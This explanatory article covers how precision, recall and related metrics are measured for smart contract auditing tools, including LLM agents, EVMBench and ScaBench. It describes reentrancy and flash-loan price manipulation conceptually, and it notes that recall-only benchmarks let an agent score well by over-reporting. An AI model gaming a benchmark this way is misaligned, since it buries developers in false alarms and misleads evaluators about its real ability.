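# Precision and recall in automated smart contract vulnerability detection, and why false positives dominate in complex codebases

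## Smart contracts, audits and automated auditors

Automated smart contract auditing uses software to search blockchain programs for bugs that an attacker could exploit. Many of these programs hold other people's money, so their developers try to find the bugs before release. An automated auditor returns a list of findings, each an alleged vulnerability with a location in the code and an explanation. A person then has to work out which are real. Researchers judge the list by its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and its recall, the share of real bugs that it reports. A common complaint is that most of what these tools report on large financial projects is false.

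### Smart contracts and DeFi protocols

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain jointly, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, a study of AI agents as contract auditors, describe how this works on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Developers write contracts in the Solidity language, compile them to bytecode and deploy them at fixed addresses. To use a contract, a user sends a transaction that names the contract, the function to run and its arguments, and may attach some currency. Every computer in the network runs the same code from the same starting state and gets the same result.

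The ethereum.org page *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a contract to a vending machine, which hands over the item without a shopkeeper once the buyer has paid enough. Anyone can call a contract's public functions, and so can other contracts, including ones an attacker has written to do so.

Decentralised finance (DeFi) uses smart contracts to do some of the work of banks, brokers and exchanges. A DeFi protocol is the system of rules for one service, written as a set of contracts. *The financial stability risks of decentralised finance* (Bank for International Settlements, 2023) lists exchanges, lending, derivatives, insurance and asset management among these services. It also observes that they deal mainly with one another, so the safety of one protocol can depend on another team's code. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu,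 Chan and colleagues, 2026) puts the assets controlled by DeFi contracts at more than $123.6 billion.

Bugs in smart contracts are unusually expensive. According to the ethereum.org guide *Smart contract security*, developers usually cannot patch a contract after deployment, and theft victims rarely recover their assets. An attacker may need only one successful transaction, and no bank can reverse the payment. In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from a fund called the DAO. Bugs can also make money unusable, as when a fault in the Parity wallet permanently locked over $300 million in ether.

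Developers can plan for repairs before they deploy a contract. In the proxy pattern, users interact with one contract that stores the balances and forwards each call to a second contract, which holds the logic. To change the program's behaviour, the developers deploy a new second contract and point the first one at it. An emergency stop is a cruder mechanism that blocks certain functions while it is switched on. Users have to trust whoever controls these mechanisms. Upgrades can also be slow because several parties often have to approve them, and an attacker can keep draining funds in the meantime.

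### What a full-scale project contains

Hu and colleagues treat 10,000 lines as a typical project size, compared with a few dozen for a contract in a tutorial. A lending protocol of that size might have separate contracts for taking deposits, recording loans, setting interest rates and selling the collateral of borrowers whose loans have gone bad. These contracts call one another constantly, and they also call standard libraries and the contracts of other protocols. A function that looks unprotected may be reachable only through another contract, several files away, that checks the caller first.

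Such a protocol needs the current value of the collateral. Contracts cannot directly access data from outside the blockchain, so developers connect them to an oracle, a service that brings this data onto the chain. Some protocols instead read the current price from a decentralised exchange on the same chain. That price is often accurate, but a trader with enough money can move it.

Some functions, such as those that create tokens, pause withdrawals or install upgrades, work only for administrators' accounts. The simplest design gives all these powers to a single owner, so anyone who steals the owner's keys can attack the protocol. More cautious teams divide the powers into separate roles or require several signatures, such as three out of five, for each use. They may also add a timelock, a compulsory wait before a change takes effect.

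### Audits, contests and severity

An audit is an independent review of the code, normally done before deployment, that produces a written report of findings. Specialist firms still do most of this work by hand. Hu and colleagues put the price at about $2,500 for 1,000 lines of code, with a wait of one to two weeks, and at $70,000 to $150,000 or more for a medium-sized DeFi protocol. Quality varies a good deal between firms. The best study how the protocol is supposed to work, while less experienced auditors tend to look only for surface patterns. Even a good audit is only one more round of review, and the ethereum.org guide warns developers against treating it as a guarantee.

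An audit contest opens auditing to the public. On Code4rena, the team behind a project (the sponsor) puts up a prize pool, and anyone who registers may search the code, typically for one to three weeks. Contests average more than 100 researchers each, according to Code4rena's *Competitions*. After the deadline, a judge rules on whether each submission is valid and how severe it is. The sponsor and participants then usually have 48 hours to comment before the judge finalizes the rulings, and the platform typically publishes a report of the valid findings.

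Contest reports are also useful for testing automated auditors. Such tests need a reference list, meaning a set of accepted vulnerabilities against which to score the tool's findings, and a contest report supplies one. EVMBench, a benchmark that OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released in February 2026, takes all 120 of its vulnerabilities from 40 Code4rena audits, as Peng and colleagues describe.

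Auditors and judges also grade findings by severity. Cyfrin, a firm that runs contests, bases the grades in its *Findings Severity* on how much damage a bug could do and how likely an attack is, with some room for discretion. A bug is High only if both are high. A very damaging but unlikely bug is Medium, as is a likely bug that does little harm.

Code4rena's *Severity classifications* for contests stop at High, but its separate *Severity classifications* for bug bounties (standing rewards for reporting flaws) include a Critical level. Nethermind, a security firm with a contest for AI audit agents, defines the lower severity levels more fully.

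| Level | Typical meaning | Definition from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A high-impact issue at the top of the scale | Code4rena (bounties) |
| High | An attacker can steal or compromise assets, or users can lose them, by a realistic route | Code4rena (contests) |
| Medium | Assets are not at direct risk, but the protocol may stop working properly or leak value under stated assumptions | Code4rena (contests) |
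| Low | The financial effect is negligible or theoretical, or the code behaves unexpectedly without real risk to funds | Nethermind |
| Informational | No effect on security or correctness: naming, documentation, style, wasted computation | Nethermind |

Code4rena rates a finding High only if its attack path is free of "hand-wavy hypotheticals". Its contest rules discourage informational findings, but many automated tools report dozens of them.

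### Generic bugs and business-logic bugs

Reentrancy is the classic example of a bug that can be recognised without knowing what the contract is for. Suppose a withdrawal function looks up a customer's balance, sends that amount, and only then sets the balance to zero. If the customer is itself a contract, receiving the money triggers its code, which can call the withdrawal function again. The balance has not changed yet, so the function pays a second time. This can repeat until the transaction runs out of gas, the fee Ethereum charges for computation. The DAO attacker used this method. Developers prevent it by setting the balance to zero before sending the money, or by locking the function while it runs.

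The dangerous order of operations appears in the code, so a program can search for it. Hu and colleagues put integer overflow in the same class. It occurs when a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold and rolls over to the smallest, like an old car's odometer.

A business-logic bug is a flaw in a protocol's economic rules or procedures. For example, a lending protocol might value collateral at the current price on an exchange. An attacker takes out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and uses it to buy so much of the collateral token that the price jumps. The attacker then borrows against the inflated value. Every line of the lending contract may work as its author intended, but the protocol is still flawed because it relies on a price that the attacker can manipulate.

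To spot such a bug, an auditor has to know what the designers intended. For example, a vault might charge an exit fee to everyone except customers who leave within a day. The exception could be a promotion or an oversight, and the code would be the same either way.

The boundary between the two classes is not always clear. Hu and colleagues count weak access control as generic, yet whether a function should be open to everyone depends on its purpose. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), which introduces a dataset for automated auditing, places access control at the top of the Smart Contract Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, alongside business-logic flaws, price-oracle manipulation and flash-loan attacks. A tool that checks only for generic patterns will have trouble detecting most of these risks.

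### The families of tools

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conventional tools into four families. Static analysers such as Slither and Aderyn look for known bug patterns in code without running it. Symbolic execution tools such as Mythril and Manticore treat a function's inputs as unknowns and calculate whether any values could lead to a bad outcome. Fuzzers such as Echidna and Medusa run the contract repeatedly on random inputs and flag any violation of a rule that the tester has set. Formal verification tools such as Certora try to prove mathematically that the contract obeys a written specification, so the value of the proof depends on someone having written the specification correctly.

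An LLM auditor uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read code and report findings. In the simplest version, a person pastes contracts into a single prompt and asks for vulnerabilities. The model has only the pasted code, so it can miss a problem that involves other files. Hu and colleagues add that findings can differ between runs on the same code.

An agent pipeline gives the model tools and lets it work in several steps. Gao and colleagues recorded agents during audits and found that they followed a shared sequence. The agents read their instructions, explored the project's directories and looked through its introductory documents. They then analysed and searched the code, traced calls and ran tests before writing the report.

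Some pipelines add a verifier, a second stage that discards findings it classifies as false. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes GPTLens as having one agent that proposes weaknesses and another that tries to filter out the false ones. Hu and colleagues' system, Heimdallr, sorts contracts into related batches, searches each batch for vulnerabilities, and then filters the results.

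Some auditing systems combine these families of tools. GPTScan, one of the systems that *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) surveys, combines a language model with conventional program analysis. Heimdallr runs Slither to map which functions call which. Gao and colleagues collected 83 "skills", packages of instructions written to help agents audit contracts. Only 19 call for a dedicated vulnerability analysis tool, and 18 of those include Slither. An agent's report may therefore contain findings that began as a static analyser's warnings.

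### Two errors and who pays for them

A false positive is a reported bug that is not real. It takes up the time of whoever does the triage, which means checking the reported findings to decide which are real and worth acting on. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days. Curl has nothing to do with blockchains, but the work is much the same because the reader has to follow the argument through the code to learn whether it holds. In a contest, the judge and the sponsor do this work, and Code4rena tells participants not to send in large volumes of poor reports. Hu and colleagues argue that with enough false alarms, triage becomes more work than an ordinary manual audit.

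A false negative is a real bug that the tool does not report. It goes unnoticed and causes no loss until an attacker finds it. Much of the loss then falls on the people whose money the contract holds, who may never have heard of the tool. Peng and colleagues warn developers that relying on agent scans alone can create a false sense of security. Too many false positives can lead to the same loss. A tired reader who has just rejected forty false findings may reject the forty-first as well, and if that one was real, the bug goes live even though the tool reported it.

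## Deciding what counts as a real vulnerability

To calculate precision and recall, an evaluator needs a reference list of real vulnerabilities and a rule for when a finding matches an entry on it. Different choices can give the same report very different scores, so two published precision figures are comparable only if the evaluators made similar choices.

### A dangerous pattern or a working attack

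Some evaluators count a bug as real if the code contains a dangerous pattern, while others require that an attacker could exploit it. *V2E* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking reported bugs by attacking them, gives an example of a function that is vulnerable under only one of these standards.

The function pays out withdrawals before it subtracts them from the customer's recorded balance, so it is open to reentrancy. Suppose an attacker with a balance of 1 ether re-enters it and withdraws that ether twice. The function then subtracts 1 from the balance twice. Before version 0.8 of the Solidity compiler, the second subtraction wraps round to an enormous number and the attacker keeps 2 ether. From version 0.8 on, the compiler adds a check to every subtraction, so the second one fails and both payments are undone. An attacker can still re-enter the function to split a withdrawal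 into several payments, but can't take out more than their own balance.

Zhang and colleagues found that Slither, Mythril and LLM-based methods flagged this function regardless of the compiler version. On a new compiler, an evaluator who looks for patterns would count that warning as a true positive, while one who looks for attacks would count it as a false positive. But the compiler does not fix reentrancy in general. If the function set the balance to zero, as the earlier withdrawal example does, instead of subtracting from it, the attack would work under any version.

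Zhang and colleagues count a bug as valid only if an attacker can both trigger it and profit from it. They took 264 contracts from SmartBugs, a collection of contracts labelled with known bug types, and asked auditors whether the bug in each was exploitable. An auditor who called a bug exploitable had to write a proof of concept, a test program that carries out the attack. The auditors judged 124 exploitable and 140 not. A tool that flagged all 264 would have a precision of 100% by the collection's labels and 47% by the auditors'.

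*Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reports a similar check of 143 SmartBugs contracts. Hand-written attacks worked on 91 of them. In 30 of the others, only the owner could reach the flaw or triggering it did no harm. Nine had no public function that let an attacker reach the flaw. Seven were labeled with the wrong compiler version, and the difference removed the reported bug.

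Counting a bug as real only if an attacker can profit from it can be too strict. The Parity wallet bug made nobody richer, so it would count as a false alarm under that rule. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by covering only five bug types that an attacker can profit from. A developer checking a whole protocol would do better to ask whether a bug could cause anyone to lose money.

### Exploitable and exploited

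An evaluator might instead count only the bugs that someone has exploited. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, Perez and Livshits (2019) searched more than 20 million past transactions for signs of attack on the 23,327 contracts that six academic projects had flagged between them. Attackers had exploited at most 463 of the contracts (1.98%) and taken at most 8,487 ether, or 0.27% of the 3.1 million ether that the flagged contracts held.

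These figures do not mean that 98% of the warnings were false. Only about 2,000 of the flagged contracts held any ether, so thieves had little reason to attack the rest. In one case, 48 identical contracts received a total of 4,867 ether from an exchange and passed it on, usually within a minute. Before it moved, anyone could have taken the ether by sending a transaction with their own address in it, but nobody seems to have noticed.

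However, Perez and Livshits also found many false warnings. They examined five of the six flagged contracts that held more than 100,000 ether and concluded that none of the reported bugs was exploitable. One tool had flagged the richest, the Ethereum Foundation's wallet, for reentrancy, although only the wallet's owners could make the calls in question. The tools also disagreed. Among contracts that both Oyente and Securify had analysed, at least one tool flagged 774 for reentrancy, but both flagged only 185.

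*Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited* distinguishes more directly between contracts that could be exploited and those that were. Seven detectors flagged 4,364 contracts, and the researchers judged 75.27% of them unexploitable. Of the remaining 1,080 or so, attackers had exploited 66. The detectors' precision is therefore about 25% if a real bug is one that an attacker could use, and 1.5% if it is one that an attacker has used. The lower figure depends heavily on which contracts held money and what attackers happened to notice. The stricter standard also can't be applied before deployment, when attackers have had no chance to exploit the code.

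### The lowest severity that counts

Most evaluators leave out minor bugs, but they differ on which bugs count as minor. Sherlock, a contest platform, accepts only High and Medium findings. Under its *Criteria for Issue Validity*, a Medium bug that loses money should cost users or the protocol more than 0.01% of the sum concerned and more than $10. For a High bug, the percentage rises to 1%. Sherlock treats a 0.01% theft as a total loss if an attacker can repeat it indefinitely.

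Sherlock's judges, unlike Cyfrin's, ignore how likely an attack is. Cyfrin grades a bug with medium impact and low likelihood as Low, so the same bug could count as real on a Sherlock list but fall below a Medium cut-off on a Cyfrin list.

Many true observations are too minor for either list. Sherlock rejects reports about wasted computation, wrong values in event logs and missing checks for the zero address. A tool that reports forty of these issues will have forty false positives when measured against a Sherlock list, even if every report is accurate.

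The evaluator should apply the same severity cut-off to the tool's report as to the reference list. Otherwise, if the list contains only High bugs, every correct Medium finding counts as a false positive. One way to do this is to discard findings that the tool itself labels as minor. Nethermind's *Scoring Algorithm*, an open-source program for scoring audit tools, discards unmatched findings labelled Info or Best Practices. However, a tool's maker could then raise its measured precision by putting those labels on its weakest findings.

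### Trusted administrators and other assumptions

The owner of a contract can often do a lot of damage, but whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. Sherlock assumes that administrators use their powers properly, unless the project's documentation says otherwise or an ordinary user can obtain the role without permission. Code4rena also presumes that privileged roles are trustworthy and dismisses reckless mistakes by administrators. Participants can still describe how an owner might abuse a power, but only in a separate report for low-risk and governance issues.

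Both platforms accept some bugs that involve an administrator. Sherlock gives two examples about fees. A finding that deposits break if the administrator sets the fee to 200% is invalid, because nobody needs a warning about that. A finding that a 20% fee stops the protocol from selling off bad loans when few customers are borrowing can be a valid Medium, because an honest administrator might set that fee without knowing the consequences.

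These defaults make sense in a contest, where the sponsor is paying and presumably trusts itself. They are less suitable for someone deciding whether to deposit money in a protocol that one stolen key could empty. Contests usually leave out bugs that require a stolen key, so an evaluator who cares about them would have to add them to the reference list.

Contest lists also omit other true findings. Sherlock rejects issues that the team acknowledged in an earlier audit and decided not to fix. Both platforms normally exclude problems with tokens that behave unusually, unless the project says it supports them. A tool that doesn't take the project's documentation as input cannot apply these exclusions.

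### How to count duplicates

A tool may report one mistake several times. Code4rena treats findings as duplicates if they have the same root cause. Under its *Judging criteria*, the test is whether a reasonable fix for the root cause would stop both attacks. Sherlock has a similar rule and may group the same logic mistake across several contracts, but it can also separate the cases if the code, the impact or the fix is different.

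Suppose a report contains ten findings. Five describe the same missing lock in five functions, and the other five are wrong. An evaluator could count this in at least three ways:

- If each of the five is a true positive, precision is 5/10, or 50%.
- If the evaluator merges them into one, precision is 1/6, or about 17%.
- If one matches the reference list and the other four count as false, precision is 1/10, or 10%.

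Merging findings that share a cause usually gives the most useful figure, because a developer who has understood one can deal with the rest quickly. The evaluator should merge false positives in the same way, since a language model that misunderstands one function may report five attacks that all depend on that mistake.

### How close a match must be

Suppose the reference list contains the flash-loan attack on collateral prices described earlier. A tool reports that the borrowing function "relies on an external price" and recommends extra validation. This finding names the right function and comes close to the right problem, but it does not describe an attack. Readers who already know about the bug will recognise it in the finding, but others may well dismiss the finding as boilerplate.

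Contest judges look for a cause and an impact as well as the right location. For full credit, Code4rena requires a participant to demonstrate the root cause and the worst damage it could do. A participant who misses the worst damage may get partial credit, and one who misses the root cause may get partial credit or nothing. Sherlock counts a submission as a duplicate of a valid finding only if it identifies the root cause, an impact of at least Medium severity and a valid path to the damage.

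Large benchmarks use language models for this comparison because reading every report by hand would take too long. Nethermind's program takes one reference entry at a time and compares it with the tool's findings in batches, usually of ten. It asks the model three times whether a batch contains an exact match, a partial match or no match, and uses the majority answer. If all three answers differ, it records a partial match. Once a finding has matched an entry exactly, the program excludes that finding from later comparisons.

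### Why EVMBench scores only recall

EVMbench sets a strict cut-off, including only high-severity bugs. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives the total as 117, slightly below the usual figure of 120. Most come from contests, and a few from security reviews of Tempo, a payments blockchain.

In EVMBench's detection test, an agent without internet access receives a project's code and writes an audit report. A judge model, GPT-5, then compares the report with the description of each listed bug and decides whether the agent found it. The score is recall, the share of listed bugs that the judge accepts as found. EVMBench also tests whether agents can repair or exploit the bugs, and a program can check those results by running the code.

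An agent may also report findings that are not on the list. Each could be a false alarm or a real bug that the human auditors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell which, so it cannot calculate precision.

Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) points out a second obstacle. EVMBench lists only some of the bugs that the audits found, so an agent could report a bug that a contest judge had accepted and have it match nothing on the list. Nethermind has a commercial interest in a benchmark that measures precision, because it sells an AI auditor with a filter for false alarms. But anyone can confirm the point by checking how OpenAI built the list, which excludes all Medium-severity bugs.

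A score based only on recall favours long reports. Peng and colleagues note that an agent could do well on EVMBench by over-reporting, since the judge never penalises a wrong finding. In their example, an agent reports 20 findings, of which 3 are real. The other 17 make work for a developer without lowering the agent's score.

### Errors in the reference list

OpenZeppelin, an audit firm that is also developing AI security tools, reviewed part of EVMBench's list in March 2026. OpenZeppelin (2026) found four High entries that, in its assessment, nobody could exploit:

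- An entry for a token exchange describes a reentrancy attack on the function that lets customers cash in their shares. Each nested call still reduces the attacker's shares, and the contract uses Solidity 0.8 or later, so cashing in too many makes the whole transaction fail.
- A payment contract supposedly accepts the same signed voucher on two different networks. The signature includes the identity of the network, so a copy fails on the other one.
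- Another entry for the payment contract relies on a subtraction wrapping round to a huge number. Solidity 0.8 prevents this too.
- On a second exchange, a customer can supposedly cancel an order twice and collect two refunds. The first cancellation erases the customer's address from the order, and the function refuses to cancel an order without one.

Two of the four errors repeat the compiler mistake from the V2E example, but here the mistake is in the answer key. An agent would therefore score higher for reporting these false alarms than for understanding the compiler and leaving them out.

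Four entries out of 120 could move a score by 3.3 percentage points. In Peng and colleagues' ranking of 26 agent configurations, four bugs separate sixth place from fourteenth. OpenZeppelin checked only the more recent audits, so there may be more errors. But the four entries all come from the Tempo reviews, so they are not evidence of a similar error rate in the contest entries, which had gone through public judging.

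### Old contests and fresh incidents

Another weakness of a reference list made from public reports is that models may have read the reports during training. Peng and colleagues, who include researchers from the security firm BlockSec, estimate that about 36 of EVMBench's 40 projects come from contests that ended before August 2025. Many of the models they tested came out after that. They did not find direct evidence of memorisation but could not rule it out.

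They therefore assembled a second list of 22 attacks on live contracts that all happened after every model in their study had been released. Each attack exploited a single serious logic flaw and caused a confirmed financial loss, so nobody could dispute that the flaw was exploitable.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent on both lists, found 47.5% of the EVMBench bugs and 65% of the fresh ones (13 of the 20 that were successfully graded). If memorisation were the main reason for its EVMBench score, we would expect it to score lower on the fresh bugs. However, the lists are not equally hard, and six of the fresh bugs were so simple that all or nearly all agents found them. Other agents' rankings changed considerably, with Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools falling from second of 26 on EVMBench to last of 8 on the fresh list. The choice of scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and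 runs commands, also changed detection scores by up to 5 points. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and 22 incidents is a small sample, so the exact rankings are probably unreliable.

They also asked five agents to exploit each of the 22 bugs, with a limit of six hours per attempt. All 110 attempts failed, even though every bug was exploitable. An evaluator who treated a failed attack as proof of a false alarm would therefore have wrongly dismissed all 22 bugs. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

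Peng and colleagues also tested the judge. They had GPT-5 rewrite reports for the 120 listed bugs in three ways. Reports in the first group had small changes but still identified the right bug, those in the second were wrong, and those in the third were wrong but began with a false statement that they matched the list.

| Judge model | Correct reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Wrong reports with a false claim accepted |
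|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 2.50% | 3.33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 0.83% | 0.83% |

The two newer judges each accepted only one wrong report in 120, and that report may have been too similar to the real bug to be a fair test. But the reports were artificial, each written by GPT-5 to be either clearly right or clearly wrong. Real tools produce many vague findings like the one about the external price, and judges may well make more mistakes on those.

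### Complete lists in ScaBench

ScaBench is an open-source benchmark that makes it possible to estimate precision. Its August 2025 dataset covers 31 projects from three contest platforms and lists 555 vulnerabilities, 114 of them High or Critical. Nethermind says the dataset includes all the findings from each contest. A tool that reports a Medium bug the contest accepted can therefore match an entry. A list of only High and Critical bugs would omit about four-fifths of the entries.

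ScaBench uses Nethermind's scoring program, which matches each entry to at most one finding and puts partial matches in a separate category. Except for informational findings, the program counts everything left over as a false positive, including duplicates of a finding that has already matched.

Nethermind acknowledges that even a complete list of what people found does not include every bug. If a tool discovers a bug that every contestant missed, the program marks the finding as false. This penalty will grow as tools improve and find more bugs that people overlooked. Measured precision is therefore likely to be too low for the best tools unless someone examines the unmatched findings by hand.

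ScaBench's curators leave out projects with fewer than five vulnerabilities or with no High or Critical ones, so the benchmark cannot measure how many false alarms a tool raises on nearly clean code. The dataset ends in August 2025, and recent models may have trained on the contest reports, so the curators plan to add new datasets regularly.

### One report under two rules

Suppose a tool produces 30 findings on a lending protocol, and an evaluator sorts them by hand. Under a strict rule, a finding is a true positive only if it exactly matches one on the contest's list, and everything else is a false positive. Under a lenient rule, partial matches also count as true positives, as do accurate warnings about an administrator's powers and new bugs that the evaluator can confirm. A lenient evaluator also merges duplicates and ignores informational findings.

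| Kind of finding | Number | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a separate entry | 6 | True | True |
| Partial match with a separate entry | 3 | False | True |
| Repeat of an exact match | 4 | False | Merged |
| Accurate warning about an administrator's powers | 2 | False | True |
| Real bug that the contest missed | 2 | False | True |
| Informational | 5 | False | Ignored |
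| Wrong | 8 | False | False |

Under the strict rule, 6 of the 30 findings are true, so precision is 20%. Under the lenient rule, 13 of the 21 findings left after merging and removal are true, so precision is 62%. For the same tool and code, most findings are therefore false positives under the strict rule but not under the lenient one.

ScaBench's rule gives a result in between. It excludes the 5 informational findings and classifies the other 25 as 6 exact matches, 3 partial matches and 16 false positives. Precision is 24% if partial matches count as misses and 36% if they count as hits.

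The lenient figure is more useful to a developer about to deploy the protocol, since each of those 13 findings points to something worth knowing. The strict rule is better for comparing tools because it leaves less to the evaluator's judgement, but it lowers a tool's score for finding new bugs. If evaluators publish the count for each kind of finding, readers can work out either figure.

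## Computing precision, recall and F1 from a scan

Once an evaluator has decided which findings are real, they can score the scan by counting four outcomes. False positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are the errors described earlier. True positives (TP) are real bugs that the tool reported, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it did not report.

Suppose two tools scan a project with 20 real bugs, and each tool reports a given bug at most once. Tool A reports 100 findings, of which 15 are real, so it has 85 false positives and misses 5 bugs. Tool B reports 4 findings, of which 3 are real, so it has 1 false positive and misses 17 bugs.

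| Measure | Formula | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15% | 75% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 85% | 25% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 15% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F2 | 5TP / (5TP + FP + 4FN) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Unknown | Unknown |

### What F1 and F2 reward

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R). The usual formula, 2PR / (P + R), gives the same result as the one in the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An ordinary average would give both tools 45%.

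Both tools have the same F1 because it weights precision and recall equally, and each tool's precision equals the other's recall. But Tool A gives a developer 85 false alarms to work through, while Tool B misses 17 bugs in the code. Hand (2020) notes in *F*, a paper on the measure, that some researchers question whether it makes sense to combine two such different quantities at all.

F-beta lets the evaluator choose the weighting. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's F-beta metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) traces it to van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval and gives the formula as (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R). A β above 1 favours recall, and a β below 1 favours precision. The effect is easier to see when the formula uses counts:

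F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

A missed bug adds β² to the denominator, while a false alarm adds 1. F1 therefore weights the two equally, F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, and F0.5 weights it a quarter as heavily. Using F0.5 reverses the F2 scores, giving Tool A 0.18 and Tool B 0.42. Ranking tools by F1 means counting a missed bug as no worse than one wasted check, which is hard to defend when the contract holds other people's money.

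### Contracts, functions or findings

The false positive rate is unknown for both tools because nobody counted the true negatives. To count them, an evaluator needs a fixed set of items, such as contracts, each either vulnerable or harmless. *SAEFUZZ* (2026), which introduces a fuzzer, compares four tools on 200 contracts, 11 of them labelled vulnerable. One of the tools, Osiris, flagged 8 of the 11 and 37 of the other 189, so its false positive rate is 37/189, or about 20%.

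Counting by contract leaves out how many warnings each contract received. In *Logic Meets Magic* (2025), a test of general-purpose language models, a contract counts as one false positive whether it has one false warning or several. The researchers gave five models 997 Solidity files from widely used projects and treated every warning as false. GPT-4o-mini flagged 846 files, a false positive rate of 85%. In a second experiment, the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether a contract had a particular type of bug, so a model that answered yes because of the wrong line would still have scored a true positive.

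A smaller or more specific unit is often more informative. *GPTScan* (Sun et al., 2023) uses one bug type in one project as its unit. On 72 projects from Code4rena contests, it reports 40 true positives, 30 false positives, 154 true negatives and 8 false negatives. The 70 positives came from 221 flagged functions, some of them repeats, so the number of positives is a poor guide to the length of the raw output.

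When the unit is a finding, true negatives have no natural count, because there is no list of all the false findings that a tool could have reported about a contract but didn't. Counting the candidate findings that the tool checked and rejected would make the false positive rate depend on how many candidates it checked. If Tool A checked 500 false candidates and reported 85 of them, its false positive rate would be 17%. If it checked 5,000 and reported the same 85, the rate would be 1.7%, yet the developer would receive an identical report.

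Researchers who detect objects in images have the same problem. *MHSnet* (2022), a paper on finding nodules in lung scans, uses the false discovery rate instead because the number of true negatives depends on how many candidate regions a model generates. The same reasoning applies to audit findings.

Counting findings can still mislead, because tools differ in how many they produce for each bug. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares several detection methods on one Java application and warns researchers not to use the number of correct alerts to measure the number of bugs found. Counting distinct bugs is safer, with findings that share a cause merged as described earlier.

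### Two rates with the same name

Many papers use "false positive rate" to mean the share of findings that are false. That share is the false discovery rate, and it can differ greatly from the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless contracts wrongly flagged. Osiris had a false positive rate of 20%, but 37 of its 45 warnings were wrong, so its false discovery rate was 82%. People triaging warnings need the false discovery rate because it is the chance that the next warning is false.

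In a table note in their evaluation of Heimdallr, Hu and colleagues define the false positive rate as false positives divided by the total found, which is the false discovery rate. They give GPTScan a rate of 97.5%, whereas Sun and colleagues report 4.39% for the same tool. The lower figure is a false positive rate in the standard sense, from a test on widely used projects that Sun and colleagues presumed to be free of notable bugs. GPTScan raised a false alarm in 13 of 296 checks. All 13 positives were false, so the false discovery rate in that test was 100%.

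On the contest projects, which allow a fairer comparison, GPTScan's false positive rate was 30/184, or 16%, and its false discovery rate was 30/70, or 43%. The gap between 43% and 97.5% is still large, but Hu and colleagues used different projects and counted differently.

Research on detecting network intrusions has the same confusion. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found at least five formulas for the "false alarm rate" in that field. One was the false positive rate, another was the false discovery rate, and a third was the share of real attacks that raised no alarm. "Detection rate" usually meant recall, but in one paper it meant precision. Erbacher also found a survey that compared these rates across papers without adjusting for the different formulas.

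Some of this is a difference in convention rather than a mistake. The statistics paper *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) lists "false alarm rate" and "false positives rate" as alternative names for the false discovery rate. Readers can often tell which rate a paper means by adding the printed rate to the precision. If the sum is 100% for every tool, as it is in Hu and colleagues' tables, the rate is almost certainly the false discovery rate.

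It is better still if a paper includes the counts, because readers can then check the precision. For one model and bug type, *Logic Meets Magic* lists 9 true positives and 14 false positives, which give a precision of 0.39, but it reports 0.82. The model's recall is also 0.82, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column.

### Specificity, balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Accuracy is the share of all items that the tool classifies correctly, or (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). It can be misleading when most items are harmless. In *Logic Meets Magic*, the model Yi-large checked 446 contracts for denial-of-service bugs and flagged none. It missed all 13 vulnerable contracts but was still 97% accurate. Erbacher argues against using accuracy in security at all, because it counts ignoring something harmless the same as catching an attack.

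Specificity is the share of harmless items that the tool does not flag, TN / (TN + FP), which equals one minus the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Youden's J is recall plus specificity minus one, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale. A tool that flags everything or nothing has a J of 0, and a perfect tool has a J of 1. A negative J means the tool flags harmless items at a higher rate than vulnerable ones. OWASP uses J to score security scanners, so a scanner with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% gets 93 out of 100.

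Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, report everything needed to compute precision, recall and F1. They repeated the experiment from *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023), which tested GPT models on the SmartBugs collection, and extended it to models with other designs. They removed the comments that mark the bugs from 142 contracts, then asked each model to check each contract for nine types of vulnerability. A second prompt turned each answer into a yes or no for every type. They ran each model five times.

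Each bug type in each contract counts as one case, so true negatives can be counted. The table gives averages over the nine bug types, and balanced accuracy is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
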